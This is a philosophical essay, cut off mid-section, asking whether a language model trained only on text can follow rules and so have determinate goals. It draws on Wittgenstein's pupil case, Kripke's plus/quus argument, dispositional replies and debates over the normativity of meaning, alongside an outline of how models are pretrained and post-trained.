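# Can a model trained only on text follow rules, and so have determinate goals and values?

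## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

The rule-following problem, in the philosophy of language and mind, is to explain what makes it true that someone is following one particular rule when other rules fit everything the person has done so far equally well. The modern discussion starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), mainly sections 138 to 242, and has mostly been about people, such as what determines a speaker's meaning when they say "plus" or "blue". The same question arises for a large language model, a computer program that produces text after training on an enormous amount of it. People who build or worry about such models routinely say that a model has goals or values. If nothing settles which rules a model follows, it isn't clear that those words refer to anything definite.

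### The pupil who writes 1004

Section 185 describes a lesson with a pupil who can already write out the natural numbers. The teacher trains him to respond to orders of the form "+n" by writing 0, n, 2n, 3n and so on, and finds no mistakes in his work on numbers up to 1000. Then the teacher asks him to continue "+2" beyond 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

The teacher tells him to look at what he is doing, but he doesn't see the problem. He thought this was what he was supposed to do, and he may even point to the earlier numbers and insist that he went on in the same way. Going over the old examples again doesn't help, because he got them all right and they fit what he is doing now. Wittgenstein suggests that this person naturally understands "+2" as the rest of us would understand an order to add 2 until we reach 1000, then 4 until we reach 2000, with the step growing by 2 at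 each further thousand. Similarly, someone might react to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip back to the wrist.

One explanation of why 1002 is right and 1004 wrong is that the teacher meant 1002. But the teacher presumably never thought about the step from 1000 to 1002, and certainly not about every step in the series. He may have meant something general, that the pupil should always write the next number but one. Wittgenstein replies in section 186 that this instruction is just another sentence, and teacher and pupil disagree about what follows from it at 1000. In section 187 the teacher says he already knew that 1002 should come after 1000. Wittgenstein grants this, but says it amounts to something like "if someone had asked me, I would have answered 1002". Philosophers still disagree about whether a fact about what the teacher would have done can make one continuation correct.

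In sections 198 to 202, Wittgenstein makes the difficulty general. An imagined critic objects that a rule can't teach anyone what to do, since any act fits the rule on some interpretation. Wittgenstein answers that an interpretation "hangs in the air" along with the thing it interprets, so adding interpretations never settles anything. He then asks what connects a signpost with the way a walker goes. Part of his answer is that the walker has been trained to react to signposts in a certain way. The critic protests that this only gives the cause of the behaviour. Wittgenstein replies that he has also indicated that a person goes by a signpost only where there is an established usage, or custom.

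Section 201 of the *Philosophical Investigations* states the paradox. If every course of action can be made to accord with a rule, then each can also be made to conflict with it, and talk of accord and conflict is empty. The section replies that the mistake was to put one interpretation behind another. There must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation, and it shows in what we call following the rule and going against it in actual cases. Section 219 puts this briefly, in G. E. M. Anscombe's translation, as "I obey the rule blindly." Section 202 concludes that following a rule is a practice, and that thinking one is following a rule is different from following it.

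Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, describes two influential readings of the pupil's case, which differ over whether it threatens the ordinary idea of a rule. Saul Kripke and Crispin Wright read it as threatening the everyday belief that someone who understands a rule grasps something that fixes the correct step in endlessly many new cases. John McDowell thinks the threat is an illusion that appears only to someone who looks at the practice from outside and treats people's words as bare marks in need of interpretation. In his view, participants can simply know which rule they and others are following.

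Ginsborg thinks both readings are wrong, because the pupil is a learner. Children copy numerals and continue series before they have any rule to apply, and on Ginsborg's view their grasp of rules grows out of a more primitive sense that one step fits the steps before it. A language model's training also consists largely of continuing what came before, but Ginsborg's "going on" is roughly *conscious* conformity to earlier behaviour, and nobody knows whether a model has that.

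It is also not obvious that the explanation can end with practices. McCullagh argues that the paradox of section 201 has a counterpart for practices, so the paradox gives no reason to prefer practices to rules in explaining what makes a use of language correct. Section 199 also makes a weaker claim than readers often take from it. It denies that only one person could have followed a rule on only one occasion, which does not exclude a castaway who kept to a rule for twenty years.

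### Accord, conformity and following

Accord is a relation between a rule and the acts that are correct under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) illustrates it with a series that begins 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. If the rule is "add 2", continuing with 12, 14, 16 accords with it, but continuing with 13, 19, 20 does not. This is true whether or not anyone is following the rule. Writing 1002 after 1000 would accord with "add 2" even if no one had ever counted that far.

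Behaviour conforms to a rule when it matches what the rule requires, whatever produced the behaviour. Suppose a program prints random whole numbers from 1 to 100, and the first five are 14, 62, 8, 94 and 36. The output conforms to "print even numbers", but also to "print no multiples of 5" and "print five even numbers, then odd ones for ever". If 71 comes next, the program has made no mistake, because it was never following any of these rules.

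Following a rule is different from conforming to it. Yamada (2010) asks what is left when we subtract the fact that my arm goes up every five seconds from the fact that I am following the rule to raise it every five seconds. *Following Rules of Nature, not the Pedestrian Muse* takes up this question. *Blind Rule-Following* (Boghossian, 2012) gives a fairly precise answer, using the example of a rule to answer every email that needs an answer as soon as it arrives. Someone who follows this rule answers promptly *because of* the rule. Conforming to a rule isn't enough for following it, since any stretch of behaviour conforms to infinitely many rules. It isn't necessary either, because a person can be following the email rule and still miss an email or fail to see that it needed an answer.

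We can also use a rule to assess what someone does when they aren't following it. Boghossian gives the example of Nora, a roulette player who bets all her money on 36 because of a hunch. We can call her belief irrational by the norms of evidence, but she wasn't following any rule when she went with her hunch. This matters for language models because much of what we know about them comes from grading their answers. We can grade a model's sums by the rule for addition without learning whether the model follows that rule or merely conforms to it most of the time.

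On Boghossian's account, a person who follows a rule has somehow accepted it, acts because of that acceptance, and acts correctly or incorrectly relative to it. The acceptance also *rationalizes* the act, which means it makes sense of the act from the person's own point of view, even if the rule is a bad one. A calculator meets every condition except the last, because its programming explains its answers but it doesn't act for reasons. It therefore follows the rule for addition in a thin sense, while only a reasoner follows it in a richer sense. The thin sense is enough to distinguish following a rule from conforming to it, since it requires acting because of the rule and being right or wrong by its standard. But Wittgenstein's question still applies, since we can ask which rule the calculator's programming embodies.

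Boghossian also imagines a malicious scientist who programs someone's brain to answer emails at once, in a zombie-like way. The victim's brain might be following the email rule, but the victim isn't, because the rule isn't the victim's reason for answering. Training a language model looks a little like this programming. But teachers also put patterns into children from outside, so the pattern's outside origin can't be what disqualifies the victim.

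### How developers make a language model

The first stage is pretraining. Developers collect text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a large network of adjustable numbers, or weights, and for any stretch of text it assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Training changes the weights so as to lower the quantity

$$-\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

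where $x_t$ is the token that actually stands at position $t$. The penalty is large when the model gave the actual token a low probability. Nobody marks the predictions as true, polite or useful. The only standard is the text that somebody already wrote.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, including academic PDFs converted to plain text. The team then trained on another 100 billion tokens, which strengthened mathematics, code and question answering. They deliberately included some sample instructions and written-out reasoning in this data, so the line between pretraining and later training is slightly blurred. A final stage on long documents produced a base model, whose basic skill is continuing text.

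Post-training turns the base model into something one can talk to or put to work. It usually has three parts:

- **Demonstrations.** The model trains on example answers, again by prediction.
- **Preferences.** Human or machine judges say which of two responses is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the difference neatly: with demonstrations the target is a curated answer, and with preferences it is a ranking.
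- **Checked results.** The model produces an attempt and a program scores it. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, gives unit tests and exact-match checks as examples. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such checks drive progress in mathematics and code but cannot reach open-ended tasks, where preferences have to do the work.

The base stages of training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model took about 47 days, and post-training took about 9. Ettinger and colleagues also released a variant trained on checked results directly after the base stages, and *Represented but misread* (2026) compares this variant with the ordinary ones stage by stage. Such comparisons let researchers ask what each stage adds.

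A model is trained on *text alone* if everything it receives in training is written text, code and numerals included, and training only ever pushes it towards text that already exists. Olmo 3 Base fits this. So would the same model after training on written demonstrations. Preference training sits on the border: the data are still pieces of text, but a judge has compared responses and found one better, which is closer to a teacher looking over a pupil's work. Checked results mostly fall outside. Whether a piece of code passes its tests depends on what happens when a computer runs it. (An exact-match check goes less far, since it only compares one string with another.)

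By this standard, the leading systems of 2026 are not text-only models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes pretraining on images, audio and video as well as text and code, followed by post-training that used reinforcement learning and human preferences. Google DeepMind (2026) has since built Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for spatial and physical reasoning, on a later Gemini model.

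Other models go beyond text by using tools. Olmo 3 Instruct trained on examples of function calling, in which a model writes a request that another program carries out. The references of the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) list an experimental vision version of V4-Flash, which DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, released separately in August 2026. The separate release suggests that the ordinary V4 models take in only text. Even so, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger V4-Pro made an average of 16.2 tool calls in search tests. Search results are also text, but the model's own request brings them in.

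So "text alone" describes base models like Olmo 3 Base and the longest training stage of many other models, but not the products most people use. The question still matters for those products. If text is enough to give a model goals with definite content, the later additions don't have to supply that content. Otherwise, anyone who says a deployed model has definite goals has to explain which addition made the difference.

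### The argument

Here is the case against determinate goals, in five steps.

1. To have a determinate goal or value is to be in a state whose content settles what would satisfy it.
2. A state has such content only if there is a fact about which rule its bearer follows.
3. There is such a fact only where the bearer shares in a practice or has contact with what its words are about.
4. A model trained on text alone has neither.
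5. So a model trained on text alone has no determinate goals or values.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The conclusion could be true even if a model behaves regularly, as Wittgenstein's pupil does in his own way, and even if something goes on inside it.

Premise 1 extends accord from rules to states of mind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's examples, being at the theatre on Wednesday accords with an intention to go, and smoking a particular cigar accords with the desire for that cigar. Now suppose that a model passes on bad news to its users in every test. If it has the goal of keeping users informed, something must settle whether silence would violate that goal in a situation unlike any of the tests. If nothing does, "keep users informed" and "keep users informed except in situations like this one" describe the model equally well. A goal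 can meet this requirement and still be vague. Someone who wants a quiet flat may have no exact noise limit in mind, but a flat above a nightclub still fails to meet the goal.

Premise 2 is more contentious than premise 1. According to the encyclopedia, accord plays the same role for rules and for mental content, so an argument against facts about rules may also count against facts about content. Premise 2 goes beyond this analogy by making content *depend* on rule-following. Wright would reject premise 2 because, on Wright's view as Boghossian reports it, we follow rules by forming intentions and acting on them, so rule-following depends on content.

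I doubt that this alone rescues the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Boghossian's earlier observation that the sceptic's arguments rely on features of content and would apply to anything that has content. A sceptic can therefore skip the rule and ask what makes an intention the intention to add 2, rather than the one the pupil seems to have.

Premise 3 is included so that the argument does not deny determinate goals to human beings. Kripke argues, using an invented function called "quus" that matches addition for small numbers, that no fact about an individual in isolation fixes which rule they follow. Without something like premise 3, this would imply that nobody has determinate goals. Wittgenstein's remarks on custom support at most the part of premise 3 about practices. The part about contact comes from a separate debate over symbol grounding, which concerns how words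 connect to things and not just to other words. Broome (2012) would reject premise 3, because Broome takes following a rule to be acting in accordance with a complex disposition, which an individual could presumably have alone.

Premise 4 is false if human writing carries enough of people's practices, or of the links between their words and things, for a model trained on it to share in either. Because premise 3 joins the two with "or", an objector needs to establish only one, while a defender of the argument has to rule out both. Premise 4 doesn't cover Gemini or DeepSeek-V4. To extend the argument to them, the defender would also have to show that pictures, search results and failed tests don't amount to contact with the world.

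## Kripke's argument that nothing fixes which rule is followed

Wittgenstein's pupil is a beginner, so readers naturally blame the pupil for taking the instruction oddly. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke raises the same doubt about a competent adult. He asks what makes it true that someone who has added correctly for years was following the rule for addition, and he argues that nothing does. Kripke presented this as Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he endorsed neither the argument nor the reply he gave on Wittgenstein's behalf.

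### Plus and quus

Suppose that Jones has done plenty of sums, but only with numbers below 57. (The choice of 57 doesn't matter. Everyone has done only finitely many sums, so some number is always larger than all the ones they have used.) Jones now meets 68 + 57 for the first time and answers 125. A sceptic tells him that he should have said 5. By "plus", the sceptic suggests, Jones has always meant a different function, quus, which Kripke defines like this:

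$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x, y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every answer Jones has ever given fits both plus and quus. He said that 20 + 30 is 50, which is right under both. If he meant quus all along and wants to keep using the word as he did before, he should now answer 5.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates two ways in which "125" can be correct. It is correct arithmetically because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. It is correct metalinguistically only if Jones's "+" stands for addition, which the sceptic doubts without disputing the arithmetic.

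Kripke agrees that the suggestion is wild and surely false. But if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false, so the sceptic asks Jones to name that fact. The sceptic grants Jones perfect memory and faultless reasoning, and lets him cite anything in his history, including what went on in his mind and not just what an observer could have seen.

The sceptic starts by questioning only what Jones meant in the past, because they need a language to argue in and so can't yet doubt what their words mean now. Once the search through the past has failed, the doubt extends to present meaning too. Today will be part of the past tomorrow, and if a complete record of yesterday contains no fact that Jones meant plus, a complete record of today won't contain one either.

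The problem extends beyond arithmetic to ordinary words. Verheggen repeats Kripke's example in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, in which someone sees a table at the base of the Eiffel Tower for the first time. They may always have used "table" to mean *tabair*, which applies to chairs at the base of the Eiffel Tower and to tables everywhere else. They never thought about the Eiffel Tower when they learned the word, so nothing they told themselves rules this out.

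In *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Sider reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that no fact about me determines that my "+" means addition and not quaddition. The second is that if no fact determines this, then it isn't true that I mean addition. Kripke spends most of his effort on the first premise, rejecting the candidate facts one at a time. In his sceptical solution, he accepts that premise and explains talk of meaning by its role in a community, to try to avoid the consequence that nobody means anything.

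### Why perfect knowledge doesn't help

The sceptic's problem is whether Jones meant anything definite at all, even though the demand for justification makes it sound like a problem about knowledge. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, explains the difference. A sceptic about our knowledge of some subject holds that our actual mental powers can't give us justified opinions about it, whereas Kripke's sceptic gives Jones unlimited powers. If a woman has forgotten the code she used in her old diary, restoring her memory would give her the answer, because there is a fact about which code she used. Restoring Jones's memory wouldn't help him. If he can survey every fact that might be relevant and still not find the one that made his word mean plus, the natural conclusion is that it doesn't exist.

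Most commentators read Kripke this way. Alexander Miller, who defends the reading in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* (2024), treats the demands for justification as a dispensable "dramatic device". Ginsborg disagrees in *Putting Wittgenstein Back into Kripkenstein* (2024). She accepts that the sceptic's conclusion is about what facts there are, but she thinks he reaches it through a claim about knowledge. On her reading, he first attacks Jones's confidence that 125 fits his earlier use of "+". Someone who doesn't know that 1002 comes after 1000 doesn't understand "+2". Likewise, if Jones doesn't know that 125 is the way to go on, he doesn't understand "+", and so doesn't mean anything by it.

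Against the standard version of the argument, Jones can reply that he meant plus, that this is a fact, and that nobody has shown why he must restate it in other terms. Ginsborg's version has the advantage that this reply doesn't answer it, because it challenges his knowledge of how to go on. Ginsborg answers that challenge by saying that Jones can know that 125 fits what he did before without first knowing what he meant. Miller, in Verheggen's summary, responds that Jones's reply to the standard version was never an easy one, because he would still have to explain how people know what they mean without working it out from evidence. The dispute affects which cases the argument covers, because Ginsborg's version begins with someone who is confident about the next step, and it is unclear whether a language model is confident in the relevant sense. The standard version needs no such person, and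 Boghossian states it without mentioning a sceptic.

### How this differs from induction

David Hume's problem of induction also concerns the step from past cases to new ones. No number of green emeralds proves that the next one will be green. Kripke modelled his sceptical solution on Hume's and drew comparisons with other philosophers too. *Some oddities in Kripke's Wittgenstein on rules and private language* argues that these comparisons are hard to reconcile with his claim that Wittgenstein invented a new form of scepticism.

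The problems are different, though. There is a fact about the next emerald's colour, and we will learn it when we dig the emerald up. We can't learn what Jones meant by waiting for his next answer. When he reaches 68 + 57 and says 125, everybody can see what he said, but not whether it is faithful to what he meant before, because 125 is a mistake if he meant quus.

The same distinction applies to a trained model that has added small numbers correctly. Testers can check whether it will also add large ones correctly, which is an inductive question. Kripke's question is whether an answer of 5 would be a mistake by the model's own rule, and a further test only adds one more answer to a finite list.

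### What an answer has to do

Kripke sets two conditions on any fact Jones might offer. First, it must pick out the right function, so that 125 and not 5 is the correct answer to 68 + 57, and likewise for every other pair of numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the extensionality condition and notes that hardly anyone rejects it. Second, the fact must show why Jones is *justified* in answering 125, so that his answer isn't just a lucky guess.

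A fact could apparently meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose a surgeon finds a structure in Jones's brain that matches addition for every pair of numbers, and Jones has never known about it. The structure would pick out plus, but it is much less clear that it would give Jones a reason to say 125.

Philosophers disagree about how much the second condition demands. Some say the fact must imply how Jones ought to use the sign. Others say the fact must guide him when he answers, or that he must be aware of it. A proposed fact may satisfy one reading and fail another.

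### The candidates Kripke rejects

Jones's past use of "plus" can't settle whether he meant plus or quus, because quus was designed to fit that use. He will likely object that he learned addition as a method, not as a list of answers. To add two numbers, he counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. The sceptic then asks what Jones meant by "count". Perhaps he meant *quount*, where to quount a heap is to count it normally unless it was made by joining two heaps, one of which held 57 or more things, in which case the answer is 5. The written method of carrying digits has the same problem, because its instructions also consist of words that Jones has applied only finitely many times. Wittgenstein's remark that an interpretation hangs in the air along with what it interprets applies to each new instruction.

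The instruction Jones engraved on his mind might be a thought rather than a sentence. Boghossian considers this because Colin McGinn had objected that Kripke never extended the argument from words to concepts. Boghossian replies that a thought can settle what "+" means only if it already has a definite content, and the sceptic can ask where that content came from. The sceptic can ask this even if thoughts aren't sentences in an inner language, because some state or event in Jones still has the content.

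Kripke argues that having a particular feeling can't be what makes someone mean plus. Suppose Jones gets a headache with a special quality whenever he thinks of the plus sign. However distinctive the headache was, he couldn't work out from it whether to say 125 or 5. A mental image has the same problem, even though an image at least resembles something. Suppose a speaker pictures a green patch whenever she uses the word "green". The patch resembles green things, but it also resembles things that are *grue*, which means green before some future date and blue afterwards. Nothing in the picture settles how she should use the word once that date arrives. She would have to know how to apply the picture, which raises the original problem again.

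Some philosophers think that Jones should look outside his mind, to an abstract object such as the addition function or what Gottlob Frege called the sense of the word "plus". The addition function does settle every case, including 68 + 57, but so does the quus function. Jones still needs a fact that connects him with one and not the other. If the connection is an idea or state in his mind, the sceptic can ask why that counts as grasping plus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George Wilson draws the lesson that nobody can first pick out a property without using language and then assign it to a word as its standard.

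The remaining reply is that meaning plus by "+" is a basic state, which doesn't consist in anything simpler. Kripke concedes that this reply may in a sense be irrefutable, but he calls it desperate. The state would belong to a finite mind yet somehow contain the right answers to infinitely many sums that Jones has never considered. Jones would also have to know about the state directly, even though he can't find it by examining his experience.

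This is the weakest point in Kripke's elimination, because calling a state mysterious doesn't show that it doesn't exist. Boghossian ends by defending the view that such states are basic, partly because he thinks the sceptic's conclusion contradicts itself. He argues that one needs a robust notion of truth to say that no sentences about meaning state facts, and that denying facts about meaning rules out that notion. Even so, a defender of basic states should explain how Jones comes to have one. Otherwise we can't tell whether a given child, parrot or language model has one too.

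### Dispositions

Kripke rejects appeals to simplicity and to calculating machines, but he gives the most space to rejecting the suggestion that what Jones means depends on his dispositions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. Similarly, on this view, Jones means addition by "+" if he is disposed to give the sum whenever anyone asks him for "x + y". This rules out the original quus, because although nobody asked Jones for 68 + 57 last year, he would have said 125 if they had.

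The first difficulty is that Jones's dispositions cover only finitely many cases. Reading a ten-billion-digit number aloud at one digit a second would take more than three hundred years, so Jones would die before he heard the whole of a question asking him to add two such numbers. He has no disposition to answer it with the sum, or with anything else. So the sceptic redefines the deviant function to agree with addition for all numbers small enough for Jones to have any disposition to add them, and to give 5 for the rest. Everything that Jones would ever say fits both functions. Boghossian points out that ordinary words have the same problem. Nobody can be disposed to apply "horse" to horses too far away for anyone to reach, so dispositions don't settle whether the word means *horse* or *nearby horse*.

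An obvious repair is to ask what Jones would say under ideal conditions, with a longer life and a bigger brain. Kripke replies that nobody knows, since such a change might drive Jones mad or lead him to answer as quus requires. We could stipulate that the idealized Jones carries out his original intentions about large numbers, but that would assume he had a definite intention to add, which is what we set out to explain.

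Boghossian thinks that the first half of this reply asks too much, since physicists accept laws about ideal gases without knowing everything that would be true if such gases existed. But he also notes that some idealisations are clearly unfair. A tortoise doesn't have the ability to overtake a hare just because it would do so if it were much bigger and faster. No one has a general account of which idealisations are fair, and in 1989 Boghossian thought that it was up to Kripke to show that the one about Jones is unfair. Later defenders of dispositions have built on this point, so the finitude problem is better seen as unresolved than as a refutation.

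The second difficulty is that a simple dispositional view can't account for systematic mistakes. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry. Asked for 19 + 19, he adds 9 and 9 to get 18, writes down the 8 and drops the 1. Then he adds 1 and 1 and writes 2, so his answer is 28. He gets 12 + 34 right because there is nothing to carry. Most people would say that Smith means addition and does it badly. But on a simple dispositional view, what he means is determined by what he is disposed to answer, so he means a function that is like addition without the carrying, and all his answers are correct.

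The view therefore has to set some of Smith's dispositions aside. It can't do this by counting only the answers he would give after checking, because he drops the 1 again when he checks. It also can't rely on the answers he would accept from a teacher, since a trusting pupil might accept quus from a bad one. Counting only the dispositions that operate when Smith isn't making an error would be circular, because an error is a departure from the function he means, and the theory is supposed to identify that function. According to Boghossian, the theory must describe the meaning-fixing dispositions without mentioning meaning or correctness, and they must turn out to be all and only the dispositions to use the word correctly. His example is a man who calls some cows "horse" on dark nights. Unless the theory can exclude those nights on independent grounds, it implies that the man's word means *horse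 or cow*.

The third difficulty, normativity, would remain even if someone solved the other two. Suppose that if people asked Jones for 68 + 57 a hundred times, he would say 125 ninety-seven times and, because of tiredness, 115 three times. This describes what he would do, but doesn't make 115 *wrong*. Nor can we define the right answer as the most frequent one, because Smith's most frequent answer to 19 + 19 is 28. Kripke's point is that if Jones means plus, he *should* say 125 if he wants to keep to what he meant, whereas a disposition determines only what he *will* say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Kripke's remark that almost all objections to the dispositional view come down to this one.

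Boghossian doubts that this is a separate objection. He takes meaning to be normative only in the sense that words have conditions of correct use. Suppose that, without using any notion of meaning, someone could pick out a set of Jones's dispositions that matched addition perfectly. We could then tell from those dispositions that 125 is correct and 115 is not, and on this view Jones would need nothing more. Kripke thinks something would still be missing, because no description of what people do amounts to a standard for what they do. Many philosophers since have denied that meaning involves any "ought" beyond correctness.

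The error problem is the most damaging objection because it doesn't depend on that dispute or on infinity. Smith's mistakes occur with two-digit numbers, and the objection requires only that someone can be regularly wrong by the standard of their own rule. Anyone who identifies what people mean with what they would say must either deny that this is possible or find a principled way to decide which of their answers count.

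### The argument doesn't depend on Jones being human

In *The Status of Content* (1990), Boghossian says that the sceptic's arguments would apply to anything with content, because they use no facts about whatever *has* the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the passage where he gives this reason.

The argument relies on the facts that Jones has done finitely many sums, that his dispositions don't cover every sum, and that he sometimes makes mistakes. All three are true of a language model. Kripke also asks what gives content to the inner state that is supposed to carry Jones's meaning, and we can ask the same about a state of a neural network. The argument doesn't depend on Jones having a body or having grown up among other people.

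A critic can't simply cite Kripke to show that a language model doesn't really mean plus, or doesn't really have the goal of keeping its users informed, because by the same reasoning the critic doesn't mean plus either. To use the argument against models alone, the critic has to name something that people have and models lack, and explain how it excludes quus for people. Consciousness may be one such difference, but Kripke's headache example suggests that having an experience isn't enough by itself. A critic who thinks some richer kind of experience would be enough is offering a straight answer to the sceptic, and still has to explain how that experience excludes quus.

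In the argument against determinate goals, premise 3 is supposed to distinguish people from models trained only on text, since it makes facts about rules depend on shared practices or on contact with the world. Kripke's sceptic gives no independent support for that premise. He leaves people and models in the same position, and a defender of the premise has to show that shared practices or contact with the world can fix which rule Jones follows, even though his past use, thoughts and dispositions could not.

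## Three senses in which a rule can bind

Philosophers who call meaning or rule-following "normative" can mean three different things. The first is a standard of *correctness*, which sorts acts into right and wrong. For example, it is correct to call a lime "green" and incorrect to call a tomato "green". The second is a *prescription*, a claim about what someone ought to do, such as "you ought to call the lime green". The third is *answerability*, which means that other people may properly challenge you, correct you and ask for your reasons.

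A burglar trying to open a safe has a goal with a clear standard of success. It doesn't follow that he ought to open the safe, or that anyone may complain if he fails. If he promised his partner he would open it, the partner may have a complaint, but because of the promise, not the goal.

### Four cases

If a thermostat's owner sets it to 20 degrees and it turns the heating off at 18, it has gone wrong by the owner's standard, although it would work well for someone who wanted 18. People don't ask a thermostat for its reasons. When they say that the heating "ought to be on by now", they mean that they expected it to be on, or that someone built it to be on.

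The rules of chess determine whether a chess program's moves are legal, but it is less clear that they prescribe anything to the program. On a common view, a prescription makes sense only where someone could violate it, and many chess programs choose from a list of only legal moves. If a bug let the program castle out of check, the opponent would complain to the programmer or the arbiter rather than to the program.

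A child who counts "one, two, three, five" has made a mistake. If she hasn't learned "four" yet, it would be odd to say she ought to have said it, since people usually assume that "ought" implies "can". Adults correct her anyway, and they ask whether she is sure long before she can give a reason. She gradually becomes answerable, partly because they treat her as if she already were.

A chatbot that gives 115 as the sum of 68 and 57 is wrong by the standard of addition. Whether it ought to have said 125 seems to depend on what the user wanted, because a novelist writing about a bad accountant might have asked for a wrong sum. Whether the chatbot is answerable for its answer is harder to settle. Unlike the thermostat and the chess program, it can respond to a challenge, offer reasons and correct itself. But if it apologised just as readily when its sum was right, it would be reacting to the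 complaint, not to the rule for addition. Even if it handled challenges well, users might still have to hold the company accountable instead of the chatbot.

### Does correctness imply an "ought"?

Kripke held that if Jones means plus, then he *should* say 125. The most direct argument for this kind of view moves from a statement about correctness to a prescription:

- **Correctness:** if "green" means green for a speaker, it is correct for her to apply "green" to an object if and only if the object is green.
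- **Prescription:** if "green" means green for a speaker, she ought to apply "green" to an object if and only if the object is green.

Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss call this "the simple argument" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009). They and Anandi Hattiangadi are among its main critics. Defenders and critics both accept the statement about correctness.

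The prescription can't be right, because nobody can call every green thing green. Replacing "if and only if" with "only if" makes it too weak, because it then implies only that the speaker has no duty to call a tomato green, which leaves her free to do so. In *What is the Normativity of Meaning?*, Whiting uses a permission instead. If "red" means red, you may apply it to something if and only if that thing is red, which Whiting takes to be equivalent to "you ought not to apply it if and only if the thing isn't red". This avoids the problem, since you can be permitted to do more than you are able to do.

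The critics mainly object that no prescription follows at all. In their view, "correct" just sorts uses into two kinds, such as the true and the false. If someone calls a red tomato green, it follows from what "green" means that she has said something false, but nothing follows about what she ought to have said. Boghossian's 1989 paper is the classic source of the simple argument, but he agrees with the critics in *The Normativity of Meaning Revisited*. If I mean addition by "+", I ought to say that 68 + 57 is 125 when I want to tell the truth, and something else when I want to mislead you. I mean the same thing in both cases, so the difference must come from my aims.

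Boghossian still counts correctness as normative, because calling a belief incorrect implies that something is wrong with it. But he distinguishes this evaluation from a prescription, since someone with misleading evidence may hold a false belief that they ought to hold.

Whiting can reply to the example of the liar that the duty not to misapply a word is only *pro tanto*, so other considerations can outweigh it. You should call a blue thing "red" if that is the only way to save your children's lives. Hattiangadi objects that a mere desire can't override a real *pro tanto* duty, yet if neither the speaker nor the audience cares about the truth, there seems to be no duty left. Whiting answers that the speaker has still violated a duty, though not a serious one. Verheggen doubts that there is anything *semantic* to criticise, since the speaker chose the word because of what it means.

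The critics have the stronger argument. A liar needs "green" to mean green to deceive anyone, and it is hard to see how the lie could also violate that meaning. But Glüer and Wikforss also point out that both sides classify uses of "green" in exactly the same way. We therefore don't need to settle the dispute to find out whether a word or a goal has definite content.

The dispute does matter to a different argument against chatbots. If meaning always brings duties with it, and a chatbot can't have duties, then the chatbot itself doesn't mean anything by what it writes. Someone who makes this argument has to defend Whiting's side and explain why a chatbot couldn't have even the trivial duty Whiting describes.

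A use of a word can also be correct in more than one way. In one of Whiting's examples, Mike calls a female fox a "vixen" because he takes it for a male cat. What he says is true, but he seems to have misused the word. Bekki calls a male cat a "vixen" because she takes it for a female fox, so she says something false while apparently using the word properly. Some philosophers conclude that the norms of meaning concern proper use of the word, while Whiting thinks they concern truth. Either way, someone who marks a chatbot's sentence false doesn't yet know whether the chatbot got the fact or the word wrong.

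### Norms that meaning produces, and norms that produce meaning

So far the question has been whether norms follow from the fact that a word means something. Glüer and Wikforss distinguish the view that they do from the view that words get their meaning from norms. On the second view, "not" means what it does because certain rules for using it are in force. A philosopher can hold both views. Alan Millar, for example, thinks that a rule-governed practice gives "green" its meaning, and that anyone who uses the word with that meaning takes on a commitment to use it accordingly.

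This makes the phrase "rule-following grounds norms" ambiguous. It could mean that standards and duties apply to people because they first follow rules. But if norms produce meaning, they must already be in force before anyone can mean anything, and so norms explain rule-following instead.

Child (2024), in *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game*, shows how meaning could depend on both rules and use. Chess is the game it is because of its rules, but those are its rules only because people play by them. Similarly, on Child's view, the rules for "not" determine what it means, and the way we use the word determines that those are its rules. Child is defending the traditional reading of the later Wittgenstein against Glüer and Wikforss, who think that Wittgenstein gave up the idea that rules determine meaning. The chess comparison doesn't explain what makes it true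 that people were playing by *these* rules and not by deviant ones that fit every game so far, so it doesn't solve Kripke's problem.

W. V. Quine also raised a difficulty in 1935 for the view that norms produce meaning. Speakers can't have adopted all the rules of language explicitly, because they would have needed a language to do it in. So the rules must be implicit in what speakers do. But then it is unclear what we add by calling a regularity in their behaviour a rule.

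Defenders of the view also disagree about what puts a rule in force. Many say speakers must follow it. Others say speakers need only accept it, as ice hockey players accept the rule against spearing an opponent with the stick even when they break it on purpose. A third group compares linguistic rules to the laws of a state, which apply to citizens whatever they think of them. If the third group is right, the rules of English might apply to a chatbot that had no attitude towards them, much as traffic laws apply to a tourist who has never read them.

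### Rules without reasons

Kaplan (2018), in *Weightless Normativity*, argues that a practice can consist of rules without giving anyone a reason to obey them. People usually eat cereal with milk and a spoon. Eating it dry is merely unusual, but scooping it up by hand breaks a rule of table manners. This counts as a rule because a word like "impolite" or "forbidden" applies to the act. Someone eating alone may still have no reason to use a spoon. Kaplan thinks that law and language are like this too.

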